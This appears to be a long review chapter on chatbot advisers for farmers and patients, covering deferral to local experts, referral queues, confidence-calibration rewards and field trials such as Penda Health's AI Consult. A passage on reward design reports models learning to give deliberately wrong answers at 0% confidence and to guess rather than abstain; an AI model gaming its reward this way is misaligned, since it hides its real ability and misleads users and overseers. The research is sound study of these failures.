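Scarce officers should see the cases where they improve most on the chatbot, which may not be the cases where the chatbot is least sure. Suppose the chatbot is right about 60% of both maize pests and tomato diseases, while the officer is right about 90% of the maize pests but only 45% of the tomato diseases. With equal numbers of each, referring every case to the officer gives 67.5% right answers, referring none gives 60%, and referring only the maize cases gives 75%.

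Learning to defer means training a model to predict when the expert will do better than it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from the errors of the model and the expert together:

L = E[1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1)].

In this formula, x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the expert's. The model refers the case to the expert if r(x) is 1 and answers it if r(x) is 0. Each 1(…) equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so a case adds to the loss only if whoever handled it was wrong. The average loss, E, is lowest when the model refers every case in which the expert is more likely than the model to be right, and answers the rest.

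This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train the model on a smoother substitute. They add "refer" to the list of possible diagnoses, and the model divides a total probability of 100% among all the options. Its loss on one training case is

−ln p(y) − 1(m = y) · ln p(refer).

The first term rewards the model for giving the right diagnosis a high probability. The second rewards it for giving "refer" a high probability, but only if the expert got that case right.

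With enough data, the model would give "refer" 0.9/1.9, or 47%, for the maize pests and its best diagnosis 0.6/1.9, or 32%, so it would refer those cases. For the tomato diseases, it would give "refer" 31% and its best diagnosis 41%, so it would answer.

Because the loss contains m, the operator needs the officer's own diagnosis of each training case, including his mistakes, and the right answer from another source, such as a laboratory. If the operator treats the officer's diagnosis as the truth, m always equals y, so the officer appears never to err and the model learns to refer every case it is not certain about. Records of officers' corrections are therefore not enough by themselves.

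Collecting these data is expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that standard training with several experts needs every expert's answer to every case. For 25 officers and 2,000 photographs, that is 50,000 diagnoses. The paper proposes asking only some of the experts about each case.

### How a queue changes the choice

The rule so far treats the officer's time as free. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fixed fee for each consultation, but a referral costs more on a busy day because it also makes other people wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for this situation. If h is the chance that the chatbot is right and C the cost of a wrong answer, the service should refer when

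C(1 − h) > M(b).

M(b) is the marginal cost of a referral when b cases are already waiting. It includes the expert's time and the expected cost of the extra delay.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $60, an officer finishes one case an hour at $6 per case, and each waiting farmer loses $1 an hour. If no more referrals arrive, adding a case behind b others costs $6 for the officer's time plus (b + 1) dollars for the farmer's wait.

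| Cases already waiting | Cost of one more referral | Refer if the chatbot's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7 | 88% |
| 17 | $24 | 60% |
| 41 | $48 | 20% |

A chatbot that is 70% sure should therefore refer the case to the expert when few farmers are waiting, but answer it itself when 17 are. If more referrals are expected, the confidence cut-offs for referral should be lower still, because the new case will delay those too.

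The operator also has to learn how often the chatbot is right at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from the cases experts review. If the chatbot happens to do well on its first few reviewed answers, the service may stop referring similar cases and never discover that most of the later answers are wrong. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by using a low estimate of the chatbot's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so it refers more cases at the start. In tests that included medical exam questions, taking the queue for experts into account lowered costs when experts were slow and made no difference when they cleared each case before the next arrived.

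The model assumes that experts are always right and that every waiting case loses value at the same rate. A real service would have to drop both assumptions. For example, a farmer whose crop has late blight cannot wait as long as one choosing seed for next year.

### When the right answer comes too late

A farmer would gain $100 by spraying if her crop has the fungus and lose $60 if it does not. The chatbot estimates a 60% chance that it does, so spraying now would bring her $36 on average. If an officer could tell her for certain, immediately and for free, she would spray only when the crop had the fungus, and her average gain would be $60.

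But if the disease spreads and the gain from spraying falls by a quarter each day, the officer's answer is still worth about $58 after CataractBot's average wait of 2 hours 40 minutes. After two days, it is worth $34, less than acting on the chatbot's guess, and after ASHABot's 59 hours, it is worth $30.

A service can avoid some of this loss by splitting its reply. It can tell the farmer right away to pick off the worst leaves and keep the rest dry, then send the pesticide dose once an officer has checked it. In the first message, it should also tell her when to expect the officer's answer and whom to call if it hasn't come by then, because she may otherwise keep waiting when nobody is working on her question.

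### The limits of local expertise

Local experts also make mistakes. One health worker in the ASHABot study described a nurse who gave albendazole, a deworming drug, to a woman three months pregnant, although women there usually get it in the sixth month. The nurse told her that nothing would happen, and the health worker reported it to a doctor.

Competent experts also disagree. One CataractBot doctor approved the advice to wait ten days after surgery before washing one's hair, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions went into the chatbot's documents, and it sometimes told patients ten days, sometimes two weeks, and sometimes "10-14 days". Sachdeva and colleagues suggest storing each doctor's preferences separately. Each patient would then get consistent advice based on her own surgeon's preferences, but this would not settle which advice is better.

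Money can bias an expert too. Two-thirds of the farmers surveyed in Ghana had previously bought sprays from a shop without advice. A shopkeeper who diagnoses a crop earns more if he finds a disease he sells a product for, so a chatbot should not treat him as a neutral adviser. Public officers may also have ties to dealers. Some of the Ghanaian officers added brand names to their drafts. Nothing in the study suggests an improper motive, and a brand name helps a farmer know what to ask for, but a service that reuses such an answer advertises the brand to every farmer with a similar report. Storing the active ingredient and adding a list of local products later would reduce that risk.

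Even official guidance can lead to wrong answers. In ASHABot's pilot, three of nine inaccurate answers came from inconsistencies in government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. Approved answers can also go out of date if a regulator withdraws a pesticide, so the software should check the current pesticide register every time it reuses a stored answer.

### When the chatbot and the expert disagree

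A chatbot has good reason to defer to a local expert who disagrees with it. An agricultural officer can turn over the leaves and smell the roots, while the chatbot may have only a photograph. A farmer who hears two opinions may be unable to judge between them, and may lose trust in the only person who can visit her field. Users can also trust a chatbot's objection too much. Health workers told Ramjee and colleagues that they would believe ASHABot over their nurse, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state government.

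The case for disclosing the disagreement is that the user bears the loss. If the chatbot had known about the albendazole and kept quiet, the woman would have had no reason to ask anyone else. Disagreement is also useful evidence. Suppose only a fungus or a bacterium could have caused the spots. The chatbot is 80% sure of the fungus, and an officer who is right 70% of the time blames the bacterium. If their errors are independent, the chance of a fungus is

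(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

That is still high enough to make spraying worthwhile, even for the farmer with $100. If the officer is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 31%, and she should follow his advice.

Disagreements between the software and the expert are best settled with the expert, before the user receives any advice. Pezego's software could show the officer which rule his edit breaks, much as AI Consult warns clinicians in Kenya. If he still recommends a banned pesticide, the service should not send that recommendation to the user.

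Once the user has the expert's advice, the chatbot should speak up if following it could do serious harm, and otherwise usually yield. ASHABot once advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, while a health worker and her nurse preferred night-time, after food. The researchers sided with the chatbot, but iron taken with food still does some good, so this was not worth a quarrel. The albendazole was. A chatbot could tell the pregnant woman:

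"Your nurse has advised you to take albendazole now, but under the guideline I use, women don't take it in the first three months of pregnancy. She may know something I don't, such as a more exact date for your pregnancy. Treatment for worms can usually wait a few days, so I recommend not taking the tablet until you have checked the date with her or the doctor at the health centre. You can show them this message."

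The woman has a safe way to wait and a question that the nurse or doctor can answer, so she does not have to decide who is right.

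## Can models be trained to state their confidence accurately?

An error of 20 percentage points in a chatbot's stated confidence can change whether a farmer sprays, pays to see an officer or ignores the officer's advice. Most models state too much confidence, partly because of how developers score answers in training.

### Why models learn to guess

Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When a question has a known answer, a right answer usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

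A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, which beats the 0 for abstaining however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right and so still scores better on average than abstaining. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

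Most of the tests that rank finished models reward guessing, so a model that admits when it does not know will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues repeat this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They think a few extra tests of honesty will not help much while the main rankings reward guessing, so they want the main tests to penalise wrong answers.

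Guessing does the most harm on subjects that the training text rarely covers. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in that text, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. How long to wait between spraying a locally sold pesticide and harvesting may be a similar fact, because few texts mention it and the model cannot work it out from anything else.

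### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose the model must also state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with the reward

c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards a right answer. The second, the Brier score, subtracts the squared gap between the confidence and the result. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

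p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model's average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is its true chance of being right and q is the confidence it states. Stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards accurate confidence in this way a proper scoring rule. The highest possible average reward, p², also rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

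Small changes to the formula can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. Without the first term, a model can earn a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the developer keeps the first term but doubles the penalty, the best average reward for a real attempt becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so on hard questions the model still scores higher with a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0.

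In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after training with each reward.

| Reward | Reading questions, easy | Reading questions, hard | Advanced maths, easy |
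|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| c − (q − c)² | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| c − 2(q − c)² | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| −(q − c)² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard reading questions but by about a sixth on the easy ones. Models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On another maths collection, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the problem. Users could not tell a deliberately wrong answer from an honest one if the chatbot did not show them its confidence.

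*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes near-certain mistakes more harshly than the Brier score does. A wrong answer loses 2.3 points at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, compared with 0.81 and 0.98 under the Brier score. The harsher penalty looks attractive when a confident mistake could poison someone, but it has no upper limit, so a one-point bonus for right answers is too small to prevent deliberate errors. With that bonus, Tan and colleagues' model got only 2% of the hard reading questions right. The problem disappeared when they shrank the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size.

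### How much the honest reward improves confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many of them. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar collections, including maths, science and trivia. In the table, the gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

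| Training | Similar questions: right | Gap | Unfamiliar questions: right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Right answers only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained only for right answers had a 37-point gap between confidence and accuracy, the same as if it had always claimed to be certain while being right 63% of the time. RLCR nearly removed the gap on questions similar to those used in training, with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the first model to analyse its uncertainty narrowed its gap only to 34 points, whereas the RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without the analysis.

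On unfamiliar questions, RLCR still left a gap of 21 points between stated confidence and accuracy, and the model could give incompatible answers on different attempts with confidences that added up to more than 100%. A developer who trains a model on trivia therefore cannot assume that its confidence will be accurate on questions about bean diseases.

### Rewarding the decision to answer

Developers can also reward a model for abstaining when it is unsure. The threshold reward pays 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns, on average,

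p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

so it pays only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which means that one mistake wipes out more than five right answers. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, and one with an 80% chance loses 0.05.

For an adviser, t is the user's action threshold. The farmer with spotted leaves has a threshold of 37.5%, so the reward is 0.625 for a right diagnosis and −0.375 for a wrong one. These match her $100 gain and $60 loss, each divided by their $160 total.

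An adviser with many users faces many thresholds. Suppose these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the software gives an answer only to users whose threshold is below the stated confidence q. Averaged over all the users, a right answer earns

∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2,

and a wrong one earns −q²/2. Doubling both gives 2q − q² and −q², which is exactly the RLCR reward. Training a model to state honest confidence is therefore the same as training it to serve a crowd in which every threshold is equally common.

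In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at this rule after a more direct method failed. They first gave the model a random threshold with each question and rewarded it accordingly. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused some questions even when the threshold was zero. They then had the model state its confidence and used software to apply the threshold.

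After training on maths, Qwen3-4B was tested on 100 very hard problems. Its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones 90% of the time, up from 72% before training. The figure for GPT-5, a much larger model, was 71%, even though it solved far more of the problems, so a model can evidently judge its answers well without being good at solving the problems. On obscure factual questions, training narrowed the gap between Qwen3-4B's confidence and its accuracy from 82 points to 46, but its confidence was still far too high, as it was right only 6% of the time.

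Wu and colleagues also trained models to rate each step of a solution, using only the final answer as feedback. In one version, they multiplied the ratings to get the overall confidence. A wrong ten-step solution could then get 80% on every step and 11% overall, which looks well calibrated but does not show where the mistake is. Using the lowest rating instead encouraged the model to find its weakest step, and it separated right steps from wrong ones better. The method suits maths, where one bad step usually spoils the answer, but farming advice with eight right facts can still help a farmer even if the ninth is wrong.

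### Training a model to hold back

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, using a separate model for each penalty size. On competition maths problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% of all replies to 2.75%, but raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and left 87.6% of replies correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut errors without badly reducing right answers, particularly in larger models.

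High penalties can make training unstable. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, then learned to answer most of them. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* how a model gets stuck like this. Their reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value in between, for a safe fallback such as abstaining. (This is the threshold reward with t = c, plus a constant.) Once a model nearly always chooses the fallback, it has almost no successes to learn from. In a maze with a safe square near the start, ordinary training led the model to always choose that square whenever c was 0.3 or more.

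Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on maths problems, each with an added instruction on how cautious to be. At the most cautious setting, errors on AIME, a school maths competition, fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But at that setting the model should have answered only when it was at least 80% sure, and the figures imply that about a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

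The training carried over to some other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions, some of them medical, the cautious setting scored 0.68 on a measure of whether a model abstains when, and only when, it should, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. In Minesweeper, where one bad move ends the game, a reward for stopping safely even raised the share of games won from 67% to 77%.

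### Do models obey a stated threshold?

If a model learned to follow any confidence threshold, an operator could type "answer only if you are 85% sure" for one user and "60%" for another. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such thresholds on trivia, using 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstentions by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised them. Even when told the chance that their answer was right, the models barely applied the threshold to it.

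Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' tests abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all of them scored lower than they would have by never answering.

Moon then trained one of the small models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an unfamiliar threshold of 30%, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But in both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 75% took the model from abstaining on nearly all questions to answering more than 90% of them. An operator could easily add such a line, since some of Farmer.Chat's users complained of long replies. The operator should therefore test abstention again after every change to the model's instructions, even one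 that looks harmless.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and have other software decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. One filter asked the model whether its own answer was true and corrected the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers. A second, the "selector", was a copy of the model trained to judge answers using 8,000 right and wrong examples. The researchers also trained the answering model in four ways with threshold rewards. The scores below are average rewards at the 65% and 85% thresholds, so never answering would score zero.

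| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version of threshold training | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Corrected self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector gave more answers than the self-check and made fewer mistakes. Terven and colleagues had tuned both on TriviaQA. On the second collection of questions, every method did worse than never answering.

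Threshold training used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000, so the comparison was uneven. Threshold training was also at a technical disadvantage because it compares each sampled reply with the others for the same question. If all the replies are answers, subtracting the threshold t from every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the model can learn about the threshold only when some replies abstain.

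Other comparisons favour training. GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than RLCR with a cut-off added afterwards, and Mohamadi and colleagues' models beat a similar combination whenever wrong answers carried a penalty. Both results come from maths, where a model can detect halfway through a solution that it is stuck. It may get fewer such warnings when it recalls a fact incorrectly, which could explain why training helped less with trivia.

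A filter lets a farming service apply a different threshold to each user without retraining anything. It also needs few examples. In Moon's test at a 75% threshold, a filter corrected with 100 checked answers did worse than never answering, but one corrected with 200 did better. The checked answers have to resemble the users' questions, though. At the same threshold, filters that Moon corrected on one trivia collection did worse than never answering when used on another with more obscure questions.

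An operator can also train the model to state its confidence and leave the threshold for answering to software. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for this that compares confidences across many questions. It is meant to let the service answer as many questions as possible at a chosen level of risk. A second term in the reward discourages the model from stating its confidence in only a few round numbers.

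### Two trials on medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with penalties on medical exam questions. With higher penalties, the models again made fewer errors and abstained more often, including on a second set of medical questions kept out of training.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once, which is closer to what happens in a medical consultation. They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 artificial patients to name three diagnoses, each with a confidence. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. It found more correct diagnoses than three separate replies from a model trained to give only one, and used less than half as much text. However, its first choice was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer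 model.

The dataset lists every plausible diagnosis for a patient, and the reward treats any of them as correct. The 40% is therefore the chance that tuberculosis is on the list, not the chance that the patient has it. A doctor would be wrong to compare it with a treatment threshold, which refers to the chance that the patient has the disease.

No farming study has trained a model to state its confidence accurately. Singh and colleagues trained their model to recall experts' facts, but not to state how sure it was of them.

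### What changes when the user bears the loss

A developer who worries about harm may want to multiply the penalty for wrong answers. If the Brier reward for a wrong answer becomes −kq² instead of −q², the best stated confidence is no longer p but

q = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

With k = 4, a model that is right 80% of the time does best by stating 50% confidence. The farmer with $100 would then reject a spray she should use, because 50% is below her threshold of 57%. That threshold already allows for the harm of a wrong answer, so lowering the stated confidence counts the harm twice.

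It is safer to multiply the whole reward, for right and wrong answers alike, by the stakes of the question. If pesticide doses count ten times as much as plant spacing, the best confidence to state is still p, the probability that the answer is right, but training gives more weight to getting the doses right. This is only a proposal, since NOHARM weights medical errors by severity to test models, not to train them.

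Tan and colleagues made a subtler adjustment by designing a range of rewards under which honesty is always best but overconfidence is penalized more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Models trained with these rewards generally erred in the intended direction. Understating confidence is the safer error when a chatbot recommends a costly spray, but it could be fatal when the chatbot suspects a stroke, so a developer should not choose one direction for every kind of advice.

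The RLCR reward treats all thresholds as equally common, but developers could give more weight to the thresholds an operator finds by surveying its users' savings, prices and distance from help. Tan and colleagues prove that stating honest confidence still earns the highest expected reward under such a weighting, as long as every threshold keeps some weight. If the operator counted only farmers with thresholds of 39% and 57%, the model would earn the same reward for any confidence above 57%, and could report 99% when its confidence was 60%. Wu and colleagues tried giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 in maths, but weights based on real farmers or patients remain a proposal.

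### Penalising omissions and needless referrals

Rewarding accurate confidence can encourage a model to leave out doubtful claims. Suppose a developer applies the Brier reward to each claim in a reply and takes the average. A claim with a 95% chance of being right scores 0.90, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.36. A reply with both averages 0.63, so the model can raise its score to 0.90 by omitting the doubtful claim, which might be the one that tells the dizzy woman when to get help. Adding up the rewards instead encourages the model to pad its replies, because every extra claim with any chance of being right raises the expected total.

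The remedy would be to subtract points for each item missing from an expert's checklist, with more subtracted for a danger sign than for a tip. Digital Green's Golden Facts could serve as the checklist. Singh and colleagues nearly doubled recall by fine-tuning a model on these facts, which makes their work the closest to a trial of this remedy in farming. However, they trained the model to imitate the experts' facts and did not penalise omissions.

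A fixed reward of zero for abstaining is also wrong when the user pays for a referral or goes without help. In the spotted-leaves example, the reward could be the farmer's average gain in dollars. If the chatbot is 95% sure, recommending the spray at once is worth $92 and a referral costing $10 is worth $85, so referring her loses her $7. If the chatbot declined to answer, its reward would be whatever she gained or lost by acting without its advice. None of the training studies used such a reward. It would also have to change with the length of the officer's queue.

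### When the truth arrives a season later

All of these methods require data on whether each answer was right. In maths, a program can check thousands of answers in minutes. But advice to a farmer may be impossible to check until the harvest, and if a patient stays at home, there may never be a diagnosis to check the advice against.

Experts can judge advice much sooner, but their mistakes distort the confidence a model learns to state. If an agronomist mislabels one in ten of both the right and the wrong answers, a model that is right 95% of the time will learn to state 86% confidence. Automatic grading can be worse. Terven and colleagues had a person review 62 replies that their software had marked wrong for not matching the expected wording, and 40 were right. They had not chosen the replies entirely at random, so the usual error rate may be lower, but a model trained on such labels would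 learn to state too little confidence in good answers.

Crop simulators could supply labels without the wait. In *Agri-SAGE*, Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues (2026) had language models draft farming advice and tested it in the crop simulator APSIM over ten past years, where it did better than standard guidelines. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) describes a system that uses simulation to check advice for a particular farm and updates the advice during the season. Both use simulation to improve the advice. To go further and train confidence, a developer could simulate "plant now" in 20 past seasons that began like the current one. If the crop survived in 14 of them, the Brier reward would train the model to say 70%. The labels would be wrong wherever the simulator left out something important, such as a local pest.

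Labels from real harvests would be more convincing. The role of chance in a harvest is not a problem in itself, because the reward needs only the result of each case and is still highest on average when the model states the true probability. But neighbours share the same weather. If 1,000 farmers in a district plant on the chatbot's advice and the rain stops, the developer gets 1,000 failures from one event. A model trained on that season would learn that its planting advice is almost always wrong, even if the rain lasts in seven years out of ten. Harvest labels therefore have to cover many seasons or many separate regions.

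Some results come sooner, within a week or two, such as whether the rain lasted or whether a laboratory found the fungus. An operator could use them to train the model's confidence in its forecasts and diagnoses, but would still not know whether the farmer was better off for following the advice.

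## How can an adviser be tested on the people who will bear the losses?

To find out whether a chatbot's advice helped a farmer, researchers have to know what she planned to do, what the chatbot recommended and what she did. Someone also has to establish what she should have done.

### Measures of reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the advice and could then change their minds. This design lets researchers measure how often people follow correct advice, how often they follow wrong advice, and how often they give up a correct first judgement because of wrong advice.

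The last of these identifies the people whom the adviser misled. If a farmer already held a wrong belief and the chatbot agreed with her, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore scores only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

Suppose a chatbot tells 100 farmers to spray, 80 of whom have the fungus in their crops. Before they asked, 40 of those 80 meant to spray, and so did 5 of the 20 whose crops did not have it. The operator tries two wordings of the same advice, each on a similar group of 100 farmers. As before, a farmer who sprays gains $100 if her crop has the fungus and loses $60 if it does not.

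| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Did what the chatbot recommended | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Disagreed at first, then switched | 25 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Followed right advice | 64 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Followed wrong advice | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gave up a correct first judgement | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Total gain for the group | $6,040 | $4,760 |

Agreement and the number of farmers who changed their minds are the same in both groups, but the new wording costs the group $1,280. Farmers are still better off on average than with no chatbot, which would have left them with $3,700. However, nine of them have each lost $60 by abandoning a correct judgement.

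Many answers are right or wrong by degree. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts changing an estimate in response to advice as good reliance if the new estimate is closer to the truth, even when the advice is wrong. By that rule, a farmer who planned to use three times the correct dose of a pesticide, but follows a chatbot's advice to use twice the correct dose, has relied on the chatbot well, though she is still using too much.

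Asking users for their first judgement may also change the result. Raees and Papangelis report that designs that make people think before they accept advice tend to improve reliance, and writing down an answer first could have the same effect. A tester can check this by asking only a random half of users what they had planned to do.

Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited members of the public or online workers, often for tasks unrelated to their lives. The medical chatbot experiments share this weakness, which is harder to fix than the previous one.

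### What a conversation loses

The cheapest test is to run a model on stored questions, which requires no users. Kpodo (2026) argues in *Beyond the model* that farm advisers also need tests of the whole system and of the process around it, with separate results for different groups of farmers. A test of the model alone would miss the error that turned "mushroom" into "mosquito". An average over all users could hide poor results among those with the least schooling. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 51% of the Kenyan sample had a university, polytechnic or higher education.

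Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much testing the model alone can miss. With doctors' help, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being at home in one of these situations, work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as call a doctor or go to hospital. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source the person liked.

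| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better on either measure than those who chose their own source.

Users left out some of the information the model needed. Its answer could change dramatically with the user's wording, for example if she mentioned that a headache had come on "suddenly" or that someone had returned from Saudi Arabia. A person who doesn't know that sudden onset matters has no reason to mention it. Users also missed some of the good advice they received, because the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations and people struggled to tell them apart.

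The two rows of the table point to different remedies. The models could name the condition when working alone, but most of that ability was lost in conversations with users, so better questions and clearer replies could help a great deal. When choosing what to do, the models alone were wrong in about 44 cases out of 100, so even a user who passed on every detail and copied the answer would often have gone wrong.

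These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better alone. It is less certain that their users would do better, since newer models still tend to answer harmless-looking questions before they have the facts. Bean and colleagues also tried to predict the failures from exam-style tests and conversations with simulated patients, but neither method worked, so an operator still needs to test with real people.

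### AI Consult: alerts in a working clinic

The participants in that study were not ill. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an adviser on real patients, although the adviser's advice goes to their clinicians. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior doctor to consult.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool, AI Consult, works. When a clinician finishes entering an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The reply appears as one of three signals. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert fills the screen until she acknowledges it, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

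Penda first considered checking the record and showing any alerts when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also found that too many red alerts led clinicians to ignore them, so it relaxed the standard for details missing from a patient's history.

The colours display confidence, and Korom and colleagues checked them against results. The table shows how often independent physicians found an error in visits that ended on each colour.

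| Final signal | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours separated good diagnoses and treatments from bad ones, but they did not help identify errors in ordering tests. A green tick was weak reassurance, because a third of the treatment plans with one still contained an error.

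The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and 108 physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The reviewers agreed only fairly well about what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

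The benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. For clinicians in the comparison group, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended on a red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how their figures compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending on a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A test that stopped after the first month would have found little benefit from the same model.

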